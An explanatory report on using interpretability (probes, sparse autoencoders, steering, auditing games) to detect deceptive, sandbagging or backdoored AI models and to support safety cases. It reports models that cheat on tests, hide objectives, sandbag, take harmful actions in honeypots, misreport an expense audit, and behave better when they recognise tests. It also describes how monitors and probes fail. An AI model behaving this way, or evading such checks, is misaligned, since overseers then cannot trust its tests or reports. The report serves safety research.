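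- Researchers had trained one model in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared near the start of its answers. They were almost absent in a clean model, and there was no signal in the flawed model on prompts unrelated to coding.
- Researchers had trained the other to please a flawed automatic grader and hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even when the prompt was unrelated to the aim, such as a simple multiplication, and never appeared in the comparison model.

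These results support the claim that the lens can reveal some hidden aims without a probe trained to detect them. They don't give a detection rate that a developer could apply to a new model, because two model organisms are too few and the researchers counted words they already had reason to look for.

Other methods answer in full sentences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one of these, LatentQA, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. LatentQA trains a second language model on the first model's activations, paired with questions and answers about them. The second model can then answer questions such as what goal the first one has, but it may do so by inferring the original prompt and guessing from that. Barez and colleagues report that this problem is severe and common, so a fluent answer is weak evidence unless someone has checked it in another way.

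### Correlation without a causal role

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information that the probe detects. To check this, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations, replacing *a* with

*a* − (*w·a* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the model was probably using something along that direction. If it doesn't, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers can also copy the component along the probe's direction from one run into another and see whether the behaviour follows.

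Accurate probes often fail this sort of check. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes that detect hallucinations, where a model makes something up. Steering with the probes did not correct the errors in any of the seven models. In all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations about as well as the probes or better.

Whether a probe needs to detect the cause of bad behaviour depends on the claim it supports. An alarm only needs to detect that the behaviour is occurring. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", model organisms that behave badly only when a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. The probe's direction is the average activation on prompts like "Are you doing something dangerous? Yes" minus the average on the same prompts with "no". It separated triggered from normal behaviour with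 an AUROC above 0.99, without any examples of the trigger. That is good enough for an alarm, at least on those models, but not for a claim about what the model is trying to do.

Barez and colleagues list evaluating alignment or safety as an inappropriate use of probing results. That seems too strict if the safety claim is only about how often an alarm works, and they themselves accept the sleeper-agent probe as a useful detector. However, an alarm based on a correlation will stop working when the correlation no longer holds, and a developer who doesn't know why the alarm works can't predict when that will happen.

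### Partial coverage

Interpretability researchers never examine everything a model computes. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest seems to be low-level bookkeeping such as grammar, so the gap may be less serious than it looks. But Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised tasks can bypass the J-space, and they warn that a bad behaviour could do the same if training had reinforced it enough. A coding agent that had planted thousands of flaws during training might no longer need to "think" about planting them in a form that the lens can detect. The lens also has entries only for single tokens, so it may miss a plan whose main idea has no one-word name.

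When a safety case relies on features, the team may choose the wrong ones to examine. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malice, finds nothing that causes deception, and declares the model safer. A feature with a harmless name could still contribute to deception. The autoencoder also reconstructs the model's activations with some error, and even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that it had captured how the model computes them.

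Careful work on tiny models has also produced disputed explanations. One group explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete. Barez and colleagues recommend stating what was examined, as in "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". This is much weaker than claiming there is no deception, but a safety case could defend it.

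### Unfamiliar inputs

The averaging probe for Gemini missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of very long ones, because it was trained only on short prompts. Deception probes can fail just as badly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Although the models had not been trained to evade the probes, the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376, with a wide spread, on subjects outside the probes' training data. This is worse than guessing and means the probes tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

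*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that some of these failures come from the probe's training examples. If the model always answers truthfully in those examples, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so the probe could be tracking either. Probes trained only on such examples scored close to zero when the model answered falsely, while those trained on both truthful and deceptive examples reached an AUROC of 1 at the final layer.

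*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Probes on Google's Gemma 3 models failed when the text's style changed, and seemed to get worse as the models got larger. After Kumar trained the probes on more styles, their AUROC on unseen styles was about 0.98 for both the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models.

More varied training data helps, but a developer still has to guess which kinds of variety matter. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) accounted for 70.6% of the differences in performance. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper bound because the probes were chosen after seeing the results, and a developer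 can get near it only by knowing in advance what kind of deception to expect.

Updating the model can also make a probe's threshold unreliable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while hardly affecting the AUROC. Checking the AUROC after each update would miss most of these failures, but measuring false alarms on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. Developers can easily do this before every release. A safety case that relies on a probe should specify which version of the model the threshold was set for.

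### The lack of trustworthy labels

All the detection rates above depend on somebody knowing which examples were deceptive. Labeling is fairly easy for cyberattack requests, because an expert can read the prompt. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, and there may be no independent way to find that out. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

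Researchers therefore use substitutes. They can instruct a model to lie, but following an instruction may look different inside the model from deceiving on its own initiative. They can train a model organism, but its flaw may be unusually easy to detect. The sleeper-agent probe study suggests that the probe worked because triggered and normal activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Researchers can also have a judge label real transcripts, as *AgentDecept* does.

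Using a judge to label transcripts causes a particular problem when deception is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a judge detects 80 of them but mislabels 2% of the honest ones. The judge then labels 278 transcripts as deceptive, 198 of them wrongly. It labels the 20 deceptive transcripts it missed as honest, so a probe that caught them would be scored as raising false alarms. Developers most want a probe for these cases, since a behavioural test would miss them too.

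### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's portfolio

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for interpretability as a reliable test of AI models. He wanted something like a brain scan that would be likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Without such a test, he thought developers would struggle to settle whether models were deceptive, because they couldn't catch one thinking deceptive thoughts. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

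Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took the opposite view a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that the methods are too error-prone and incomplete to show that a model isn't deceptive, since researchers who find no deception may have missed it. He didn't think behavioural tests could provide high reliability either. He recommended continuing to invest in interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

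The Jacobian lens is probably the best evidence so far for Amodei's side. It needs no labelled examples of deception, takes little compute, and revealed traces of two hidden flaws on prompts where the models' behaviour looked normal. A scan would need to do this for flaws that nobody had planted, and a negative result would need to justify some confidence that the model had no such flaws. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Amodei's company, say they aren't comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

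Nanda's doubts about reliability have held up well. Probes with excellent scores have failed on longer prompts, different styles and retrained models, and the labelling problem makes it hard to know how reliable any deception detector is. The Gemini results also support his advice to combine methods, because the probe and the language model did better together than either did alone. (He is one of the paper's authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.)

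But developers also need evidence that interpretability is useful as an extra layer. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents investigating a model gained no clear benefit from activation oracles, tools similar to LatentQA. The hallucination probes were often no better than the model's own confidence. A developer who adds an interpretability method to a safety case should therefore show that it catches failures that cheaper behavioural tests miss.

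## A safety case resting on interpretability, step by step

In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of three safety cases for a future model, the first of which relies mainly on interpretability. Roger Grosse wrote them for the company's Alignment Science Blog, according to the forum post *Anthropic: Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. All the evidence is hypothetical. Grosse described experiments nobody had run, assumed they went well, and looked at what the results would support. He thought none of the sketches fully succeeded, and he didn't specify a maximum acceptable risk.

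The imagined developer can't rule out that its model is able to cause a catastrophe, so an inability argument is no longer available. It also can't rule out that the model is capable of three kinds of sabotage:

- The model could sabotage the organisation that uses it, for instance by slipping subtle flaws into software over many sessions.
- It could hide its abilities or motives during testing and reveal them after release. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging".
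- It could undermine oversight, for instance by giving false marks when the developer uses it to grade safety tests.

### The two claims

The first claim, C1.1, is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off an alarm based on its features, which would prompt people to study the session. This depends on the developer finding features well enough that any worrying pattern of reasoning is very likely to trigger the alarm if it happens consistently enough to cause a bad outcome.

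The second claim, C1.2, is that the developer would catch the model if it adjusted its apparent abilities, motives or behaviour depending on whether it was being tested. To check this, the developer steers the model to believe that nobody is monitoring it. If the model behaves the same on a test with and without this steering, the developer concludes that it wasn't adjusting its behaviour on that test.

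C1.1 is close to a control argument, because it allows that the model may have harmful goals and relies on an alarm to stop it. C1.2 is about whether behavioural tests are valid. If true, it would answer the defeater that the coding agent passed its 2,000 tasks only because it recognised them as tests.

### Choosing features and watching them

A sparse autoencoder produces a "dictionary" of features that may have millions of entries, far too many for people to examine. The developer narrows them down in five steps:

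1. It trains dictionaries on the activations at every layer of the model.
2. It lists human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans.
3. A weaker AI model labels all the features, and the developer keeps those whose labels match the list. The weaker model must have shown no sign of sabotage abilities in tests, since a model with those abilities might mislabel features on purpose.
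4. The developer instructs or steers the main model to misbehave and notes which features become active.
5. People examine the candidates by hand and sort them into features of moderate and high concern.

Some features, such as deception, are of moderate concern. One instance probably does little harm, but frequent activation in some context might be a sign of a bad tendency. The system points these features out to the user and, if the user agrees, logs the text for analysis. Other features, such as the intention to carry out a harmful plan, are of high concern. When one of these activates, the system ends the session, and researchers study the transcript if they have permission. After more than a handful of activations, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

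This last rule leaves almost no room for false alarms. Suppose the developer watches 100 high-concern features, and each activates by mistake in one harmless session per million. If the mistakes fall in different sessions, there will be about 100 false alarms in a million sessions, and the developer will have withdrawn a harmless model long before then.

### Steering what the model believes

C1.2 relies on "truth features", Grosse's term for features that correspond closely, but not necessarily perfectly, to whether the model treats a statement as true.

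The developer makes two versions of each test. One opens with a statement that the model is talking to a real person and that nobody is monitoring it, and the other with a statement that this is a pre-release test. The developer then steers along the truth feature's direction so that the model acts as if it believed the opening statement. Some of the tests are honeypots, scenarios that give a malign model an opportunity to misbehave and a reason to take it.

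In the hypothetical evidence, the model passes in three ways:

- Its scores on ability tests are not significantly higher when it believes it is unmonitored. A sandbagging model would do better in that version, because it would have no reason to hold back.
- It never takes the opportunity to misbehave in a honeypot that it believes is real.
- The features of concern are about equally active in both versions.

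Suppose a model solves 40% of hacking tasks when it believes it is being tested and 65% when it doesn't. The developer then has good evidence that the model is sandbagging. If it solves 40% both times, either the model isn't sandbagging or the steering failed to change its belief.

The developer also needs enough tasks to notice a difference. If there are 100 tasks in each version and the developer treats them as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 40% is

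√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.07

A gap under about 14 percentage points would then not be statistically significant, so the model could hide quite a lot of ability. With 10,000 tasks in each version, the developer could detect a gap of about 1.4 points.

### The four validations

The first validation (V1.1) tests the features on three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malign AI. At least one feature of concern must activate every time an organism misbehaves, and none may activate in harmless situations. The developer also switches the features off and checks that the bad behaviour stops, to show that the features help cause it.

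If features keep their meaning when a model goes through further training, the developer can find them once in the base model and reuse them in the model organisms. If they don't, the developer has to repeat the whole search in each organism, without using any information about how that organism was trained. Either way, three organisms are a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from the ways a model can go wrong, catching all three would only give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the share of such models that the method misses, because (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

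The second validation (V1.2) is meant to show that the dictionary isn't missing an important feature. The argument uses backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Grosse expects that someone planting a backdoor on purpose would need fewer training examples than misalignment that arises by accident. If a backdoor needs at least *B* examples in the training data, and a dictionary has to see something *R* times to learn a feature for it, then a dictionary trained on a random fraction *f* of the data will see about *fB* examples. The developer therefore needs

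*f* ≥ *R*/*B*

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, have since provided a value for *B*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

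If a dictionary needed 25 examples (an invented figure), the developer would have to train it on at least a tenth of the data. That is 26 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 260 billion, and 2.6 trillion for a model trained on a hundred times as much data.

In the third validation (V1.3), the developer checks that the truth features activate on statements the model treats as true, and that steering them changes the model's behaviour as a change of belief would. The developer runs these checks in situations similar to the openings of the tests, so that the results are likely to apply there too.

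The fourth (V1.4) is a game that tests the whole procedure. A red team builds a misaligned model that tries to misbehave undetected in a specific situation, and a blue team tries to catch it using every step above. The red team knows the blue team's procedure but not which features the blue team watches. The red team also has to explain how such a model could plausibly arise in training, for example through data poisoning. In the sketch, the blue team catches every model, either in the act or before release.

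The blue team did much worse in a real game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It couldn't reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. Probes were more promising than methods that used only the models' outputs, but they also raised false alarms. The game had only one blue team and a few models, so it doesn't give a general detection rate, but it does show that the sketch was optimistic in having the blue team succeed every time.

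The final check on the whole case is a game between a red team and a blue team, but Grosse wasn't sure what should count as a win. If the red team wins one round and the blue team then improves its methods and wins the rest, those methods may be good only at catching that red team's models.

### Fiction and misleading labels

A feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" would probably activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Grosse thought it might be hard to distinguish this from the model considering a harmful plan of its own. There may be no set of features that activates during malign reasoning and at no other time.

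Later work gives only a little reason for hope here. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that openly fictional stories changed how a model represented facts much less than role play did. Perhaps models keep stories somewhat separate from the part they are playing. But the paper studied factuality, not harmful intent, and a user can always ask a model to role-play a villain.

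Features can also fail to activate when they should. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used GemmaScope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models, to examine cases where a model was plainly lying. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of these cases, and only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. This is a serious problem for the third step in choosing features, which relies on automatic labels, but less so for the fourth, where the developer looks for features that activate when the model misbehaves, whatever their labels.

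### Missing and unstable features

Grosse worried that V1.2 might need too much data or too many features to be practical. Souly and colleagues' results make this worry more concrete. In their largest models, 250 documents in 260 billion tokens is about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so the dictionary would have to be large enough to include a feature for something that rare. A dictionary trained only on the original data could also miss the backdoors they planted during fine-tuning. However, their value for *B* may not apply to sabotage, because producing gibberish is much simpler than hiding a plan.

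The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. Dictionaries with about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. A developer who found no dangerous feature in one dictionary might have found one in another.

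This problem now looks less serious. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that recur across dictionaries account for most of a dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and predict the model's output. Those that don't recur mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. They also tend to lie in the same small subspaces, which different dictionaries divide up in different ways. A developer could perhaps monitor the whole subspace instead of a single direction. But a backdoor's trigger may be a rare surface pattern, so a feature that doesn't recur could matter a great deal even if it has little effect on average.

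Features can also change their meaning while a model is running, and here the evidence since 2024 supports Grosse's concern. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. If *s* is the probe's score for an answer, they measured

margin = Σ [*s*(right answer) − *s*(wrong answer)]

over a set of questions. A positive margin means that the model represents the right answers as more factual. They included conversations where the user had asked for opposite answers in the probe's training data, so that it would track facts and not just the answer the model was supposed to give.

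They then replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for general questions. The accuracy of Gemma's answers fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on the general ones. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, so larger models may be more prone to them.

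This could undermine the truth features too. In some conversations, steering in the same direction had opposite effects at different points. Late in a long honeypot, a developer who tried to convince a model that nobody was monitoring it might instead convince it that someone was. The researchers tested only a few conversations and used probes rather than dictionary features, but V1.3 would still have to cover long conversations and role play to rule this out.

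Grosse also worried that steering might produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong or behaves differently from normal. Researchers have since tried steering real models to reduce evaluation awareness.

### Unrealistic model organisms

Both V1.1 and V1.4 depend on model organisms, but misalignment might arise differently from the flaws that researchers plant. Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that many organisms are too easy a test. They studied 33 organisms trained on narrow topics, some their own and some from other researchers. When they subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's on the first few words of random text, the difference often revealed the topic. An AI agent with access to these results was over 30 times better at identifying training details than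 an agent that could only chat with the models.

A developer could therefore pass V1.1 because its organisms carry traces that a naturally misaligned model wouldn't have. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes made the organism worse at learning the intended behaviour. Minder and colleagues couldn't rule out other problems.

How a model organism is trained can matter as much as its flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained some on documents that describe the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrate it, and they also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which had another AI write many texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.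 Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, and it largely disappeared for models trained on conversations and then trained harder not to confess.

Sparse autoencoders gave the auditor little benefit on any type of model. This result doesn't test the sketch directly, because the auditor saw features from 50 general prompts and had no prepared list of features to watch. But it is hard to reconcile with a safety case that depends on features detecting every model organism.

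*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a study by Szablewski and colleagues in which interpretability results depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained the model organism. The paper recommends checking that an organism's activations look natural before using it. This check would make V1.1 more convincing, though nobody knows exactly what natural misalignment would look like.

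### What the case needs besides interpretability

Even in this sketch, features never carry the argument alone:

| Part of the case | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Alarms in use | People who read transcripts to find out what the model was doing |
| Steering experiments | Ability tests and honeypots, whose results show whether behaviour changed |
| Automatic labelling of features | Tests showing that the labelling model is incapable of sabotage |
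| Validation of the features | Model organisms with known flaws |
| Assurance that the model hasn't learned to suppress its features | Records showing that the developer kept the features out of training |

Without reading transcripts, the developer couldn't distinguish a real plot from a story about Voldemort. It can't always read them, because it has promised some outside customers privacy. Grosse thought this gap might be acceptable, since organisational sabotage and attacks on oversight mostly concern the developer's own use of the model.

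The labelling model could also become a problem. The developer trusts it because it is too weak to deceive anyone, which is an inability argument supported by behavioural tests. If only a stronger model can understand the subtlest features, the developer would first need another safety case to show that the stronger model is trustworthy.

The imagined developer also takes precautions that don't involve features. It reads transcripts of failed tasks to check whether the model was really trying, and fine-tunes the model on ability tests where it can. It compares models of different sizes, because a sudden drop in score as models get larger could indicate sandbagging. It also uses a separate filter to detect openly harmful outputs.

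Grosse's second sketch is about limiting the harm a model could do if it were malign, and the third is about what the model's training rewards. He kept the three sketches separate for clarity but expected a real safety case to mix their methods, and perhaps others. For example, he suggested using feature detectors as a stronger monitor in a control argument. In 2025, Anthropic tried writing something close to a complete case for models it was already using. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that working with real deployments revealed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed.

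## Using interpretability to check behavioural tests

If a coding agent passes 2,000 tests because it recognises them as tests, reviewers who read only its work may be unable to tell. The agent's activations might contain a sign of this recognition, and researchers can change those activations and rerun the tests, as Anthropic has done with several of its models. This method is simpler than Grosse's 2024 proposal to steer truth features, because researchers only suppress the idea of a test and don't need to make the model believe a particular statement.

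### How the check works

1. Run the test normally. Record how often the model misbehaves and how often it mentions that it might be in a test.
2. Find a direction *v* in the activations that represents "this is a test". One way is to give the model two prompts that differ only in this respect and subtract the activations on one from the activations on the other.
3. Run the test again while steering against that direction, replacing *a* with *a* − *αv*. If *α* is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model writes nonsense.
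4. Repeat the third step with random directions of the same length.
5. Compare the rates of misbehaviour.

Step 4 matters because any large push may damage a model enough to change its behaviour. The developer should therefore compare the steered rate with the rate under random steering, and not only with the normal rate. There are several possible results:

| Result of suppressing the test direction | What it probably means |
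|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rises, but hardly changes under random steering | Recognising the test was holding misbehaviour down, so the normal score is too good |
| Misbehaviour rises just as much under random steering | The steering is damaging the model, and the experiment gives little information about tests |
| Misbehaviour stays the same and the model mentions tests less | The good behaviour probably doesn't depend on this direction, though the model may recognise tests in some other way |
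| Misbehaviour stays the same and the model mentions tests as often as before | The steering probably failed, so the developer has learned nothing about the score |
| Misbehaviour falls | Recognising the test made the model behave worse, or the steering made it less able to act |

Suppose the coding agent plants flaws in 30 of its 2,000 tasks when the developer suppresses the test direction, and in none under random steering. The rate for work that the agent believes is real might then be closer to 1.5%, and the developer would have to withdraw its claim that the rate is below 0.15%. If the agent plants no flaws under any steering, the developer can keep the claim, provided that the steering did stop the agent from recognising the tests.

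### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes one such experiment in detail. The researchers tried 14 directions. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four of these had become more active on alignment tests during training. The remaining four directions came from pairs of prompts. One pair consisted of a prompt describing an AI being tested in a simulated conversation and a prompt describing an AI talking to a user.

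The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, some of which gave the model a chance to delete evidence against itself. Anthropic also tested whether the model would sabotage research or go along with financial crimes.

| Test | Runs that mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with a test direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | From 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
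| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Steering against ten random features had a smaller effect and produced no misbehaviour. For at least some directions, this is the first result in the earlier table. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

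The size of the effect is uncertain. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14, so luck probably inflated it a little, and 8 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The effect is still large enough to matter. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. The problem seemed to be gone in Sonnet 4.5 under normal testing, but with the most effective direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was only slightly better than Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's rate was measured without steering, and steering might have raised it too. On research sabotage, much more of the improvement remained under steering, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time.

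The researchers also steered a version from earlier in training. Its misbehaviour rose more than the final model's, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic took this as a sign that later training had improved the model in ways unrelated to test recognition. The final model may instead have been harder to steer. Steering along almost every direction reduced the earlier version's mentions of tests to zero, so it may have removed more of that version's awareness of being tested.

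In another experiment, an AI auditor held longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5, using 50 sets of instructions. In one scenario, the model managed a mine and learned that toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. When the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it kept maximising production and treated the poisoning as a manageable trade-off. Across the audits, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. This would matter in a safety case because a developer needs different safeguards for a model that goes along with harmful instructions than for one that pursues its own harmful aims.

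Anthropic looked for unstated awareness in another way as well, using logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the two models by computing

amplified logits = *L*₄.₅ + *α*(*L*₄.₅ − *L*₄)

where *L*₄.₅ and *L*₄ are the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. In one honeypot where Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned a test, the amplified model did. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was already leaning towards that thought, although it doesn't show that the thought affected its behaviour.

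### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially misuse and following harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere.

This result could be interpreted in two ways, with opposite consequences for a safety case. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, the model may recognise bad requests partly by considering whether they are tests, and it would do the same with real ones. In that case, steering removes a protection the model normally has, and the unsteered score is the better guide. thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. A developer could start by checking whether the test directions are also active when real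 users attempt misuse.

Steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often, but in some cases it hardly changed the model's unstated awareness that it was being tested. Fewer mentions are therefore not enough to show that the steering worked.

Anthropic reported some "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Opus 4.8, though these appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated the awareness. It also objects that most of the AI evaluators were from the same model family, so their agreement might only reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic again found significant rates of evaluation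 awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words.

More recently, Anthropic has read activations with a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at each token into a short description. An AI investigator uses it to look for places where the model's internal state doesn't match what it writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an expense audit in which the model noticed that it might count a receipt twice. The model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but the descriptions of its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report double-counted the receipt and left out the note.

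Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, lists cases in which the model seemed to recognise a test, didn't mention it, and behaved well. In others, the model seemed to recognise a test but still took an unauthorised action. As in OpenAI's study of warnings, then, awareness doesn't always lead to good behaviour.

These readings can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is, because the investigator mostly examined transcripts that other monitors had flagged, and the transcripts came from early versions of the models. The readings also involve no intervention. A description of the model's activations can suggest that it suspected a test, but only an experiment can show whether it would have acted differently without that suspicion.

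### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had believed the honeypots were real, so there is nothing to compare the steered results with. Hua, Qin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by training a model organism with a harmless habit. It tended to add type hints (notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds) in tests and to leave them out in ordinary use. It had also learned that a particular cue always meant a test.

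When the researchers then steered the model away from the idea of a test, it wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even with the cue present. They had calculated the steering direction using the model from before they trained the habit into it, which makes the result more useful to a developer who doesn't know what a model has learned to do in tests. The experiment is good evidence that steering can recover a model's ordinary behaviour. But type hints are a narrow habit that the researchers planted, and a general tendency to behave better when watched might not respond to steering in the same way.

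Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied the same kind of direction to six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each model, the direction at the best layer separated real conversations from the prompts of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. (The two sets of prompts also differ in subject and style, which may account for some of this.)

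The direction hardly predicted what the models wrote. An AI judge rated each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model knew it was in a test, and the correlation between these ratings and the activations never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. For four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well. The models also rarely mentioned tests, so there was little to correlate.

Yet when Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models, pushing towards the "evaluator" end of the direction raised the average rating in three of them, by up to about 0.7 points in one 7-billion-parameter model. Pushing the other way had less effect and didn't reliably lower the ratings, which were already close to zero. Steering along a direction can therefore make a model talk about tests even if that direction isn't what normally makes it do so. A developer making a safety case therefore needs evidence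 from unsteered runs too.

They also compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from different stages of training. The direction barely changed after the first round of fine-tuning. Directions from any two later versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to the pretrained model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. A developer could probably reuse a direction between late stages of training but should not take it from the pretrained model.

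### A blind auditing game

Researchers steer against evaluation awareness to answer a specific question about an existing test. An alignment audit is more open-ended, because investigators don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a game to test whether audits work. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (the automatic graders that developers use in training) would score highly, whether or not users wanted it. For example, the model had learned that these graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also picked up supposed grader preferences that the researchers had described to it but never rewarded.

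Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that define the model) and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

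The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so interpretability may not explain the difference in results. Searching the data for documents about reward models might have been enough to find the objective. The game also included only one team without this access, and only one model. It does show that investigators with full access can find an objective nobody has told them about, which clean results on a fixed set of evaluations could not establish.

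### Benchmarks of auditing tools

Measuring what each tool adds requires many models and repeated audits. *AuditBench* provides 56 models for this. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary chat plus one extra tool at a time, and ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour.

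| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

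White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which the researchers had trained on documents describing the behaviour and then trained less thoroughly not to confess. On these models, the average success rate across five white-box tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% without them. A tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time, and it needs no access to activations. White-box tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. The best white-box tools were activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and a form of steering based on prompts that had made models confess.

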